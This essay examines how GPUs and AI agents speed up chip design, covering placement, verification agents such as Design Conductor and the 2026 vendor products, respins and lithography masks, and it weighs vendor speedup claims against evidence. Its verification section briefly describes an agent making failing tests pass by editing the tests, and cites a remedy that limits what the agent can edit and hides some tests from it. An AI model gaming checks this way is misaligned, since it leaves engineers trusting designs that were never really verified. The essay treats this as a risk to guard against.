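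Training a neural network is similar, except that the computer adjusts the network's weights instead of component positions. Researchers at Nvidia and the University of Texas at Austin used this similarity in 2019 to build DREAMPlace, which runs analytical placement on GPUs with software made for deep learning. DREAMPlace uses AI's hardware and programming tools, but its results come from the older mathematics, and it does not learn from earlier chips.

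In the Nvidia keynote *Accelerating the Design of Next Generation Computing Systems with GPUs*, Halepete (2022) reported that DREAMPlace was up to 43 times faster than the best academic placer and could place ten million cells in five minutes. The figure covers global placement, which finds approximate positions for the cells before other software fits them exactly into rows. A placer 43 times slower would take about 3.6 hours to do the same job.

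Halepete also said that taking one partition, or section, of a large chip through synthesis, placement, clock wiring and routing took days, and that engineers repeated this many times before tape-out. If one pass takes three days, saving three and a half hours makes it about 1.05 times faster. Over 20 passes, this saves about three days if engineers start each pass as soon as the previous one ends.

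GPU placement has since spread to other tools. In *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Songhori and colleagues (2021) added DREAMPlace to Google's system to place the standard cells after each set of macro choices. Synopsys reports that a prototype GPU placer for its Fusion Compiler layout software ran up to 20 times faster than placement on CPUs.

The same hardware can save much more time on a longer job. Gooch (2026), in *Accelerating Product Design from Silicon to Systems*, reports that GPUs cut the turnaround of one analog design, which depends on detailed circuit simulation, from 40 days to five. The speedup is only eightfold, but it saves 35 days, about twelve times as much as 20 passes of faster placement would save in the example above. Tape-out comes earlier only if the rest of the chip was waiting for that circuit. Gooch, writing for Synopsys, concedes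 that faster individual tools are "valuable, but not sufficient".

### Searching over tool settings

Layout software has many settings, including how tightly it packs cells, how much weight it gives to timing relative to power, the shape of the floor plan, and the order of its optimisation steps. The best combination differs from block to block, and experienced engineers have traditionally found a good one by trial and error. DSO.ai and Cerebrus automate the trials and use reinforcement learning to choose the next settings based on the results so far.

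In each trial, the software runs some or all of the layout process with one combination of settings, then measures the power, timing and area of the result. A search needs a single number to compare trials, so the engineers have to decide how much each quality is worth. One simple score, where lower is better, would be

$$S = 0.5\,\frac{P}{P_0} + 0.3\,\frac{A}{A_0} + 0.2\,\frac{T}{T_0}$$

where $P$, $A$ and $T$ are the power, area and total timing shortfall, and the zeros mark the values from the engineers' current layout. A trial that uses 4% less power and 1% more area with the same timing scores 0.983, so the search would prefer it to the current layout's 1. A layout that breaks design rules or misses timing too badly would fail whatever its score.

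This search can run far fewer trials than AlphaChip. Mirhoseini and colleagues say that their method needs hundreds of thousands of scored examples, which is why it uses a proxy that takes milliseconds to compute. A search over settings can score the finished layout instead of a proxy that is only weakly related to the chip, but each trial may take a day. Ten settings with four values each give about a million combinations. At a day per trial, running 100 trials, 25 at a time, takes four days and 100 machine-days, plus the software licences, and tests about one in ten thousand combinations.

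Learned predictors can speed up some trials. Halepete described a neural network that estimates how far the supply voltage drops across a chip. Including input preparation, it took 18 minutes where a commercial tool took 3 hours, a speedup of 10 times. The prediction alone took 3 seconds, a speedup of 3,600 times. With a reported accuracy of 94%, the network could help reject weak layouts early, but the remaining layouts would still need the full check before tape-out.

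Synopsys proposes using the time saved by faster placement to search more of the design space. It suggests GPUs could let DSO.ai explore a space 15 to 20 times larger "with the same finish timeline", which would give a better chip on the same date. The estimate seems to assume that placement takes up nearly all of each trial. If placement were a quarter of a trial and became 20 times faster, the team could run only about 1.3 times as many trials in the same period. A search that scored layouts straight after placement could come closer to Synopsys's figure, but it would again rely on a proxy.

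Automated layout can also reduce the number of engineers a task needs. Halepete reported that NVCell, Nvidia's system for drawing standard cells, had doubled productivity in production use and made 12% of the cells smaller. But many blocks reuse the same library of cells, so drawing them faster saves work mainly when a company moves to a new process, and would do little to shorten the schedule of a later chip that uses the same library.

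Architects can apply the same kind of search to design-space exploration at the start of a project, where the benefit is usually a better architecture. AI models can also redesign the circuits inside a block, as OpenAI reports doing for its Jalapeño chip. Newer products give AI agents more of the process. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes one such product, Synopsys's Autopilot, as a set of seven specialised agents.

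### AMD's reported gains

The broadest claims for these tools in commercial use concern AMD. In January 2026 Synopsys announced that the World Economic Forum had honoured it and AMD for their use of AI in chip design. Synopsys said AMD had roughly doubled productivity across design and verification, explored 25% more design options, cut overall design costs by a factor of five, and halved the time to sign-off, the final approval of the layout. The Forum wrote in its own report that the approach "doubled the speed for chip design".

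AMD seems to have benefited in all three ways: fewer engineer hours, an earlier sign-off, and a somewhat wider search for better designs. The 25% is small compared with the 15- to 20-fold expansion that Synopsys envisages, which would make sense if AMD preferred to save time. But Synopsys sells the tools, and the announcement does not identify the chips or the baseline, or explain how the gains were measured.

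The cost figure is hard to reconcile with the productivity figure. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts human labour at 50 to 70% of the cost of a chip design. Doubling engineers' productivity would therefore cut the total by 25 to 35%, while a fivefold reduction is a cut of 80%. Even eliminating labour costs would leave 30 to 50% of the total. The fivefold figure probably covers less than the full cost of a chip, such as one stage or one kind of task.

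Halving the time to sign-off would do the most to speed up delivery, but the time saved depends on how much of the work AMD's figure covers. In Wang's hypothetical 24-month project, all the work before tape-out takes 16.8 months, so halving it would save 8.4 months. If the figure covers only integration and physical checks, which take 4.8 months, the saving is 2.4 months. Either saving would be much larger than faster placement alone could give, and on an established node much of it could translate into earlier delivery. Synopsys does not identify an AMD product that shipped earlier as a result.

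## Verification and AI agents that design chips

Verification, or checking that a design works, is usually the largest job in a chip project, and a fast layout tool is of little use without a working design. In 2026 the three leading makers of chip design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, all promoted AI agents that do parts of verification, and Synopsys claimed speedups of up to 50 times. Verification also affects how long manufacturing takes, because a missed bug can force the company to manufacture the chip again.

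### Why verification takes so long

Even a small circuit can have more possible inputs than anyone can test. One that adds two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion, possible pairs of inputs. A computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Most blocks are harder to check than an adder because they store information, so their response to an input also depends on earlier inputs.

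Engineers therefore test a sample. They list the situations that matter, such as a full buffer or two requests arriving together, and track coverage, the share of the list that their tests have reached. Random tests reach common situations quickly and rare ones slowly. If each test has a probability $p$ of triggering a bug, the probability that $N$ tests all miss it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^N$$

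If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a bug, a million tests still have a 37% chance of missing it, and cutting that chance to 5% takes about three million tests. Late in a project, engineers write tests aimed at the remaining gaps and work out why other tests are failing. Both jobs need a lot of skilled labour.

Verification continues because a missed bug can mean paying for new masks. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of a mask set for TSMC's N2 node at more than $30 million.

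Estimates of verification's share of chip design vary with the quantity measured. Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of project effort. In their first paper, Krishna and colleagues give a common estimate of over 50% of total spending. Wang assumes 35% of calendar time for a scenario. These figures are compatible because many engineers can check different blocks at once, which makes verification's share of labour larger than its share of calendar time.

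### Simulation, formal proof and emulation

A simulator runs the RTL on chosen inputs, and a pass shows only that the design behaved correctly on those inputs. A formal tool represents the design mathematically and searches for any sequence of inputs that would break a stated property, such as "the buffer never loses an item". Emulation on reprogrammable hardware is fast enough to run an operating system or a real application, but it also tests only the situations that come up during the run.

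An example from Wang shows how the methods differ. A buffer passes items from a sender to a receiver, and a "ready" signal controls when the sender may send. To shorten a slow signal path, an engineer stores the ready signal in a register, which delays it by one clock cycle. If the receiver then stops, the signal change reaches the sender a cycle late, and the sender sends one more item, which is lost unless the buffer has a spare slot.

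A simulation will pass if the receiver is always ready. A formal tool should find the failure within a few cycles, unless someone has configured it to assume that the receiver never stalls. An emulator will lose an item only if the software happens to stall the receiver at the wrong moment, and the first visible symptom may be a crash millions of cycles later.

| Method | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
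|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Correct behaviour on the inputs tried | Behaviour on any other input |
| Bounded proof | No violation of a property within a set number of cycles | A violation after more cycles |
| Unbounded proof | The property always holds, under stated assumptions | A missing property or a false assumption |
| Equivalence check | Two versions of a design match in a defined way | A bug that both versions contain |
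| Emulation | Correct behaviour on long, realistic workloads | Events that those workloads never cause |

Most of these distinctions come from Wang, who also warns against treating a result from one kind of check as if it applied to another. For example, a proof about the RTL does not show that the finished layout meets its clock speed. An agent that receives only "pass" from each tool could mistake a bounded proof for an unbounded one.

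### How an agent finds and repairs a bug

A verification agent is a language model that can run design tools, read their output and edit files. In the system Synopsys (2026) demonstrated in July, a coordinating agent turns the specification, the design, existing tests and the user's instructions into goals. It then directs specialised agents that plan tests, run them, fill gaps in coverage and find the causes of failures. The cycle repeats until the design meets its coverage goals.

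Krishna and colleagues describe the steps in more detail for Design Conductor, the agent built at Verkor. Before writing the code for a processor's multiplier, the agent listed seven scenarios to check, including two multiplications in a row and a branch that arrives during a multiplication. It traced them cycle by cycle and recorded two major and three minor concerns. It then wrote the code and a set of tests for each module.

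Next the agent tested the whole processor against Spike, a widely used simulator of RISC-V, the open instruction set that the processor implements. It ran the same program on both and compared every value they wrote to a register or to memory. In one run, the design's third write stored the wrong value in the wrong register.

The agent converted the simulator's recording of 403 signals into a spreadsheet and wrote a Python script to search it. When the program running on the processor jumped to a new address, the processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump. It should have discarded that instruction but executed it. The agent identified the faulty discard logic, proposed a repair, changed the code and reran the test.

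Agents speed up the reading, reasoning and editing in this loop, but the simulator still takes as long as before. Suppose an engineer needs 20 hours to diagnose and fix a failure, and the tests then take four hours to run. An agent that does the engineer's part in half an hour is 40 times faster at that part, but the whole loop drops from 24 hours to 4.5, a 5.3-fold speedup. The speedup is larger where failures wait days for an engineer, and smaller where simulation already takes most of the time.

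### When the design and its tests share a mistake

Tests can't reveal a misunderstanding that went into writing them. Wang gives the example of a requirement to "preserve throughput", which could mean one transfer every clock cycle, a certain average rate under bursts of traffic, or a limit on delay when the receiver is busy. An agent that picks the wrong meaning can write both the design and the tests to match it, and every test will pass.

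Commercial products increase this risk by giving both jobs to one system. Synopsys says its Verification AgentEngineer interprets the specification, generates the RTL, plans the tests, builds the test environment and corrects failures. Adding a second agent as a reviewer gives only limited protection, because the two may have similar training data and will read the same ambiguous sentence. An agent may also make a failing test pass by changing the test. Sometimes the test is wrong, but Wang argues that changing it amounts to changing the specification and needs separate approval.

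Wang's remedy is to let the design agent read but not edit the reference model, essential checks and timing limits, and to hide some tests from it. Spike was the independent reference for Design Conductor's processor, but RISC-V is unusual in having such a reference for free. For a new kind of accelerator, engineers may have to write one, which limits how much of the job an agent can shorten. Krishna and colleagues expect design teams to move verification work earlier for this reason, so that the agent has an integration test to aim for when it starts writing RTL.

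### Design Conductor

In the March 2026 paper, Krishna and colleagues report that Design Conductor turned a 219-word specification into the finished layout of a processor core in 12 hours, without human help. They believe this was the first time an autonomous agent had taken a complete, working processor from specification to layout.

The specification was for a simple core called VerCore that handles 32-bit whole numbers, starts at most one instruction per cycle, and processes instructions in their original order through five stages. It also named the layout software and required the agent to check its work against Spike. The agent laid out several complete variants to find out which was fastest. Without being instructed to, it chose a four-stage multiplier and a way of resolving branches early that limited the delay to one cycle per branch taken.

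| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 hours |
| Clock speed | 1.48 GHz |
| Clock speed requested | 1.6 GHz |
| CoreMark, a processor benchmark | 3,261 |
| Area without caches | 2,809 square micrometres |
| Design kit | ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process |
| Manufactured chips | none |

The layout meets timing at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the requested speed. The researchers stopped the run at a set amount of AI usage, so the agent might have improved the layout further. They compare the benchmark score to that of an Intel Celeron laptop processor from about 2011. The clock speed is calculated because ASAP7 is a research kit that no foundry uses to manufacture chips. Manufacturing the core would require a new layout on a commercial kit. The design also excludes the core's caches, the small fast memories that hold its instructions and data.

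The twelve hours of running time exclude the human work of finding a specification that the agent could follow. Krishna and colleagues report that the wording had to be tight and measurable. The specification limits the average number of cycles per instruction to 1.5, and without that limit the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. They could have learned this only by trying other versions of the specification.

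The agent also made mistakes that an experienced designer would avoid. It sometimes read RTL as if it were ordinary software, in which one line runs after another, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter signal path. Timing reports from the layout tools exposed such errors, but this required extra runs. When the agent missed a timing target, it tried to restructure the processor before looking for a simpler cause. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects still need to guide the system.

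They nevertheless predict that teams using such agents will tape out the most complex designs in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. That baseline is too long because it includes about six months of manufacturing, which leaves 12 to 30 months for design. If design took three to six months, the chip would reach the market in nine to 12 months, still two to three times faster than now. However, the reported evidence is limited to a small core and some debugging on a larger processor.

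### Version 2.0 and its limits

Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* reported a much harder project, in which the agent spent 80 hours designing VerTQ, an accelerator for running language models. The agent used models released in April 2026 and a redesigned system around them. VerTQ implements TurboQuant, a Google algorithm that compresses a language model's working memory of the text it has already processed. Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware for the algorithm, which answers the objection that the agent might have been reproducing public RISC-V designs from its training data.

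The agent started with a page of instructions, the TurboQuant papers and an existing software version. It chose an architecture, wrote and tested the modules, and connected the simulated design to vLLM, a common program for running language models. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units. Its layout for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, runs at the 125 MHz specified in the instructions. The paper estimates that the design would occupy 5.7 square millimetres on TSMC's 16-nanometre process. The functional tests ran in simulation, and the instructions left connecting a physical FPGA for later.

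VerTQ was harder to check than VerCore because its output could differ slightly from the software reference and still be acceptable. The agent had used less precise arithmetic in places to save space, so it had to trace each discrepancy to find out whether it came from rounding or a bug. Most came from rounding, but one came from a fault in the unit that calculates exponentials, and the agent replaced that unit's formula with a more accurate one.

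The main system test covered all 36 layers of a small language model but only 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, because the team had too few simulation servers. Krishna and colleagues say an emulator or a larger server farm could allow a test of 32,000 tokens. An agent can write such a test quickly, but running it still requires enough machines. The team also instructed the agent to ignore all error conditions. A company selling the chip would have to make it handle many of these conditions and verify that it does.

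The same paper illustrates how much work verification takes. The agent designed a unit for adding and subtracting 32-bit numbers and spent most of its effort testing it. This small unit took about nine hours and used 2.1 times as much AI processing, measured by cost, as the whole VerCore processor. Its 918,000 test cases covered only about one in 20 trillion of the possible input pairs. Part of the effort went into reaching an unusually high clock speed, so verification does not account for all of the extra processing.

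Some of the remaining problems concern judgement. The agent proposed complicated RTL changes where a small change to a layout script would do, and sometimes aimed for an unrealistic clock speed. When asked a simple question about a design, it could spend 20 minutes rechecking an answer it already had. Human review limits the schedule most, and Krishna and colleagues call it the major bottleneck. Their only remedy so far is for designers to think through the power, speed and area targets before the agent starts.

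### The commercial claims of 2026

Software vendors report their largest gains in the same part of the project. Cadence (2026) launched its ChipStack agent in February with a general productivity claim and later announced a specific example from Nvidia. Synopsys published its 50-times figure in July. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) compares the three companies' announcements around that month's main chip design conference. CIMdata carries a Cadence release with comments from customers, including the chip company Tenstorrent.

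| Company | Task | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Writing RTL and tests, planning and running tests, debugging | Up to 10 times the productivity | Work without the agent |
| Cadence and Nvidia | RTL validation | Over 40 times faster | A typical five-week loop, cut to under a day |
| Synopsys | Producing validated RTL | Up to 50 times faster, 20% more coverage | Verification without Synopsys's agents |
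| Siemens | Characterising a cell library | More than 10 times faster | Earlier turnaround |
| Synopsys and AMD | Debugging | 25 to 40% less time per cycle | Earlier debug cycles |
| Cadence and Tenstorrent | Formal verification of three blocks | Up to 4 times less time | Earlier verification time |

Unlike the other figures, Siemens's is for characterising a library, which means calculating the speed and power of each standard cell under many conditions so that other tools can predict how a layout will perform. As with drawing the cells, the time saved affects a chip's schedule mainly when its library is new. Siemens also promotes what it calls self-verifying agents, which check their decisions against conventional physics-based software. These checks should catch a wrong timing prediction but would not catch a misread requirement. Siemens says its Fuse agent, launched in March, coordinates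 tools across the full design process.

Nvidia's five-week loop is the closest to a calendar figure because it includes a duration. If the next step could not start until the loop ended, completing it in a day would save about a month. Cadence says that each Nvidia engineer "will use" the agents this way, which is more a plan than a finished project. Futurum's *Cadence and Synopsys Accelerate Agentic EDA Race at Computex* attributes the figure to Nvidia and adds that OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent, directs ChipStack in this workflow.

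The baseline for Synopsys's 50-times figure is very loosely defined. A footnote describes it as "traditional verification workflows not powered by AgentEngineer technology", which could mean a well-automated team or one doing most of the work by hand. The announcement also says the demonstration compressed weeks of manual labour into hours, so the baseline seems to include a lot of human time. The coverage figure is also ambiguous, because a 20% improvement on 80% coverage could mean 96% or 100%.

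Customers' own results are much smaller. Tenstorrent reported that verification took up to four times less time in a three-month trial on three important blocks. In AMD's evaluation, a system that Synopsys (2026) built with Microsoft to find the causes of failures reduced cycle time by 25 to 40%, a speedup of 1.3 to 1.7 times. An undated Synopsys page reports productivity gains of up to 2 times for early customers of its agents, and 5 times in select cases. Some of the gap may come from newer models, since the agents are improving quickly. Vendors can also choose what to demonstrate, while customers work on their own designs.

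The difference between a 4-times and a 50-times speedup affects a project's length less than it appears to. In Wang's hypothetical 24-month project, verification and debugging take 8.4 months. Making all of that work 4 times faster would save 6.3 months, and making it 50 times faster would save 8.2. How much of the work is sped up matters much more. If debugging takes half of those 8.4 months, cutting debugging time alone by 25 to 40% would save only 1.1 to 1.7 months. Vendors could make their claims far more useful by saying how many months of a real project the claims cover. Burke also asks for named customers and audited baselines behind the 50-times claim, and notes that Futurum, Burke's employer, does paid work for technology companies.

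### Autopilot and GPT-Synopsys

At the end of September 2026, Synopsys moved from individual agents to a platform for coordinating them, called Autopilot. *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, an announcement in Design & Reuse, describes how the platform also gives agents shared skills, a lasting memory and access controls. The agents cover verification, system validation, layout, analog circuits, manufacturing and simulation. Customers can also connect AI models and agents from other companies. Downing reports that Synopsys expects general availability by the end of 2026.

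The Autopilot announcement lists "up to 50x faster verification closure" and a 30% productivity boost among results from "market leaders". In a conference demonstration in July, Synopsys had used the 50x figure for the time needed to reach validated RTL. If the two announcements refer to the same result, the later description is broader. The 30% figure is closer to what customers have reported, though a team could see both a very large gain on one workflow and a modest one across its whole job.

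Two days later Synopsys and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, an AI model that they will develop for chip design. Today's agents mostly connect a general-purpose model to design software. According to the companies' announcement, *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys* (Design & Reuse), OpenAI will license Synopsys's tools to develop a model that can operate them as an expert engineer would. Engineers will set an objective, such as meeting a clock speed or completing verification, and the agents will run tools, change the design and repeat until they have a result for the engineers to review.

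The companies have signed a multi-year agreement to share revenue and say early work with leading chip companies is under way. They give no speedup figure. The technical idea is plausible because design tools return measurable feedback that models can learn from. Training should help most with choosing tool settings and with errors like Design Conductor's confusion between RTL and ordinary software. It will help less with an ambiguous specification, since simulation results don't show what the customer meant.

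### The value of an avoided respin

Most chips do not work well enough the first time. Wang cites the Wilson Research Group's 2024 survey, in which only 14% of projects for application-specific and other integrated circuits achieved first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version was good enough for production, and 75% finished behind schedule. These figures are rough indications, because participants reported their own results and the study's sponsor sells design software, but they fit Wong and colleagues' statement that A0 silicon rarely goes into production.

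In a respin, for example, engineers might take a month to find and fix the fault, the factory four months to make new wafers, and the packaging house another month. That adds six months and the cost of new masks. A change confined to the wiring can be quicker and cheaper, particularly if the factory has kept some wafers that have transistors but no wiring yet.

Better verification can therefore save manufacturing time without making any factory step faster. In this example, avoiding the respin saves four months of fabrication, compared with the four days that faster manufacturing saves in Wang's central scenario.

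To avoid a respin, though, a team has to catch every serious bug, since one is enough to require new masks. A simple model shows how hard that is. If designs go to the factory with an average of $\lambda$ serious bugs, and the bugs occur independently, the probability that a chip has none is

$$P(\text{no respin}) = e^{-\lambda}$$

A 14% success rate corresponds to an average of about two serious bugs per design. The table shows what happens if better verification removes some of them, assuming that one respin fixes the rest and takes six months.

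| Share of remaining serious bugs caught | Success on first silicon | Average delay from a respin | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 5.2 months | none |
| Half | 37% | 3.8 months | 1.4 months |
| Three quarters | 61% | 2.3 months | 2.8 months |
| Nine tenths | 82% | 1.1 months | 4.1 months |

Catching half of the remaining bugs would save an average of 1.4 months, though most projects would still need a respin. Each further bug caught saves more time on average, because it is more likely to be the last one. The model overestimates these savings because some respins have causes that RTL verification cannot find, such as a faulty analog circuit or excessive power use. It also assumes that every project starts with an average number of bugs, but a company reusing a proven design will start with fewer than one building something new.

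By this reasoning, the 20% gain in coverage that Synopsys reports could matter as much to a delivery date as the 50-times speedup. But coverage counts only the situations on the team's list, and the bugs that reach silicon may well be in situations that nobody thought to list. An agent could help find those bugs by suggesting new situations, but completing the existing list faster would mostly save engineers' time. The best test would be the first-silicon results of chips that agents have verified. Those results will take time, since a design that tapes out in December 2026 will not be back from an advanced factory until spring 2027 or later.

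## Faster computation of lithography masks

Computational lithography, the calculation of mask shapes that follows tape-out, needs more computing than any other step in chip manufacturing. Nvidia's cuLitho software moves this calculation from CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, to GPUs. In 2024 Nvidia reported that the software made the calculation 45 to 60 times faster in tests with TSMC. In 2026 it reported an improvement of 20 to 50% in use at TSMC.

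### Why a mask cannot copy the layout

Light spreads out, or diffracts, when it meets features close to its wavelength in size. Advanced factories print their finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the narrowest lines are about 14 nanometres wide. The optics collect only part of the spreading light, so the image on the wafer loses fine detail. Corners become rounded, lines shorten at their ends, and the width of a line depends on how close its neighbours are. If the mask copied the layout exactly, some lines would print so thin that they broke, and others would merge with adjacent lines.

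To compensate, the foundry may widen the end of a line on the mask into a hammerhead so that the printed end reaches the right place. Later steps such as etching also change the size of the shapes. IBM Research's *IBM and Synopsys Demonstrate EUV OPC Workload Runs >11,000 Cores* describes how software first adjusts the target to allow for those steps, then corrects the mask for the optics, and finally checks that a mask maker can produce the result.

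### The correction loop

The standard method is optical proximity correction (OPC). Software cuts the outline of every shape into short segments and moves them a little at a time until the simulated print matches the target. Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, describe the version that Nvidia and IMEC, a Belgian chip research centre, tested together. Each round begins by simulating the brightness of the image at every point $r$ on the wafer:

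$$I(r) = \sum_k \lambda_k \left| (O \otimes \Phi_k)(r) \right|^2$$

$O$ describes the light leaving the mask. The software breaks down the behaviour of the optics into simple patterns $\Phi_k$ with weights $\lambda_k$, and $\otimes$ means blurring the mask with a pattern. The resist, a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, records the image, and the printed edge falls roughly where the brightness crosses a threshold.

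The software then measures the distance from the printed edge to its target, known as the edge placement error (EPE), and moves the mask segment to reduce it. A simple rule for the move is

$$\Delta s = -\frac{\text{EPE}}{M}$$

where $M$ is how far the printed edge shifts for each nanometre of movement on the mask, measured at the same scale. If a line prints 6 nanometres short and $M$ is 2, the software extends the mask shape by 3 nanometres. It accepts only moves that obey the mask maker's rules, such as the minimum gap between shapes. Moving one segment also changes the light that reaches its neighbours, so the line may still be slightly short on the next simulation, and the software goes round again.

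Inverse lithography technology (ILT) uses a similar loop but treats the mask as a grid of pixels and searches for whatever pattern would print the target best. That pattern usually has curved outlines. ILT typically takes about ten times as much computing as OPC. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Up Computational Lithography With The Power And Parallelism Of GPUs*, users report that one ILT mask can occupy more than 10,000 processor cores for several days, and they would like it to take less than a day.

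### What GPUs and neural networks contribute

A GPU is fast when it can perform the same operation on thousands of pieces of data at once. Image simulation suits it well but takes only about half of OPC's running time, so by Amdahl's law even instant simulation would make the whole job about twice as fast. For a 50-fold speedup, the work left on the CPU can take no more than 2% of the original running time.

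Most of the other half is geometry, such as combining polygons, finding each edge's neighbours and checking mask rules. This is harder to run on a GPU because the data are scattered in memory and different edges need different treatment. A CPU program usually moves edges one at a time, so each move can take account of the previous one. On a GPU, two neighbouring edges may move towards each other at the same time and end up too close together, even though each move is allowed on its own. Nvidia's programmers had to make the parallel calculations share information about such moves. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that cuLitho checks mask rules 33 times faster than a CPU program and finds neighbouring shapes 165 times faster. cuLitho also keeps data on the GPU for as long as possible, because the standard link to the CPU is over 30 times slower than the GPU's memory.

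Curved masks make the geometry even harder, because calculating the gap between two curves takes a repeated search instead of the single subtraction needed for parallel straight edges. In SemiWiki's *GPU-native mask rule checking eliminates the curvilinear mask rule check bottleneck* (2026), Siemens reports a method that runs mask rule checks on curved masks 14 to 37 times faster on a GPU than on CPUs, depending on the accuracy required.

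A neural network can give the OPC loop a better starting point. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained one on masks that had already been through 16 rounds of ordinary OPC. For a new layout, the network receives the target shapes, a simulation of how they would print uncorrected, and a map of how the image would respond to changes in the mask. It predicts the finished mask, and the software converts that prediction into movements of the original segments. OPC starts from there and needs half as many rounds. It still simulates the print and checks the rules, so it can correct the network's mistakes. The final masks were as accurate as those made without the network.

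On 25 EUV layouts from IMEC, GPUs alone made OPC 34 times faster on average, and the network made it another 1.7 times faster, for a total speedup of 57 times. Most of the speedup therefore comes from hardware and reprogramming rather than machine learning, as it did with DREAMPlace. The factor of 1.7 excludes training time. A foundry can reuse a trained network on later chips if the optical model and the type of layout stay the same, which is more likely on an established node than on one still in development.

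### From 60 times to 20 to 50%

Nvidia (2024) announced that cuLitho was going into production at TSMC. It reported that, in tests on the two companies' shared workflows, cuLitho computed curved masks 45 times faster and conventional "Manhattan" masks, which have only horizontal and vertical edges, nearly 60 times faster. Nvidia said that 350 of its H100 systems could replace 40,000 CPU systems, and that generative AI could double the speed again by supplying a near-perfect first mask.

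In June, Nvidia (2026) made a much more modest claim, that cuLitho gives TSMC a 20 to 50% improvement in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" over CPUs at the same cost of ownership. Other figures fall in between. Semiconductor Engineering reported in early 2025 that individual functions ran up to 40 times faster, but a complete ILT job ran only a little over 15 times faster. In May 2025, Nvidia claimed a speedup of up to 25 times with Blackwell, the generation of GPUs after the H100.

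| Source | What it covers | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, March 2024 | Test workflows with TSMC, curved masks | 45 times faster |
| Nvidia, March 2024 | Test workflows with TSMC, conventional masks | nearly 60 times faster |
| Semiconductor Engineering, early 2025 | One complete ILT job | over 15 times faster |
| Nvidia, May 2025 | Lithography on Blackwell GPUs | up to 25 times faster |
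| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, February 2026 | OPC on IMEC layouts, with neural network | 57 times faster |
| Nvidia, June 2026 | Use at TSMC | 20 to 50% better cost effectiveness or cycle time |

The price of GPUs explains much of the gap. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that a factory correcting 30 mask layers a day would need 353 GPU systems or 40,690 CPU servers. Each GPU system replaces about 115 servers, but the computing cost per layer falls only by a factor of 5.7. This implies that a GPU system costs about 20 times as much to own and run as a server. A foundry with a fixed budget would therefore get 5.7 times as much computing from GPUs, not 57 times.

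That is still well above 20 to 50%, possibly because TSMC uses the extra speed for harder calculations. The IMEC tests included a version that corrected each mask for three focus settings instead of one. This version ran 24 times faster than the simpler CPU calculation when it used the neural network, and 14 times faster without it. If cost rises in proportion to running time, a 14-fold speedup would make each layer about 1.4 times cheaper, which is within the range Nvidia reports for TSMC. This explanation is a guess, since neither company has described the calculations TSMC runs.

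The cycle time in Nvidia's statement may also include work that cuLitho does not speed up, such as waiting for a machine, moving files and reviewing results. If cuLitho made part of the cycle 45 times faster, that part would have to take up about 20 to 51% of the original cycle time to shorten the whole cycle by 20 to 50%. TSMC's current CPUs may also be faster than the ones in earlier comparisons.

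Nvidia does not specify the process node, the layers, the CPUs, the start and end of the cycle, or which gains were in cost and which in time. Quartz (2026) interprets the range as "either cost savings or cycle time reduction". The distinction matters because a foundry could use the whole gain to reduce its computing costs without delivering masks any earlier.

Foundries could already shorten the calculation by using more CPUs. Nvidia estimates that a typical set of masks takes at least 30 million hours of CPU time. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA's cuLitho to Speed Up Computational Lithography for 2nm and Beyond*, Nvidia's H100 processor uses 89 masks, which would mean about 340,000 hours per mask. A thousand CPUs would need two weeks for one mask, and ten thousand would need a day and a half. IBM found that on a test chip, the running time of the main OPC correction step did fall in proportion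 as the number of cores rose from 2,000 to 11,400, although the final rule checks scaled less well. GPUs may therefore save more money than time on an urgent mask.

### The saving in days

Nvidia says processing a photomask takes two weeks without cuLitho. If the calculation takes two weeks, a 20 to 50% cut saves 3 to 7 days. If "improvement" instead means the work runs 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast, the saving is 2 to 5 days.

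The table below applies the larger saving to the wait for first wafers. It assumes that making a mask takes 12 days, processing a wafer takes four months, and each stage starts when the previous one ends.

| Stage | Now | With a 20% cut | With a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask calculation | 14 days | 11 days | 7 days |
| Mask making | 12 days | 12 days | 12 days |
| Wafer fabrication | 120 days | 120 days | 120 days |
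| Total | 146 days | 143 days | 139 days |

The whole sequence becomes 1.02 to 1.05 times faster, close to the 1.03 that Wang assumed for manufacturing. Nvidia also says that cuLitho can process a mask overnight that would otherwise take two weeks. That would save about 13 days and make the sequence 1.10 times faster.

Even these savings may be too high for a complete chip, because a factory can start production once the first few masks are ready. Wafers reach the later layers weeks or months after the early ones, so computers can calculate the remaining masks in the meantime. Faster calculation therefore finishes the chip sooner only if it speeds up those first masks, or a later mask that would otherwise have delayed production.

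### Making the masks

After the calculation, the mask maker still has to produce the mask, which is a slow physical job. The eBeam Initiative, an industry group for electron-beam technology, found in a 2017 survey that mask makers took nearly 12 days on average to deliver a mask for 7- to 10-nanometre processes. Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* gives 11 days for a similar group. These surveys are old, and newer EUV masks may take longer.

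An electron-beam machine writes the pattern onto a blank plate. The newest machines use many beams at once. In a survey published by the eBeam Initiative (2020), mask makers reported that writing with these machines took about 12 hours on average. If the whole job still takes 11 or 12 days, writing takes up only about 4% of that time.

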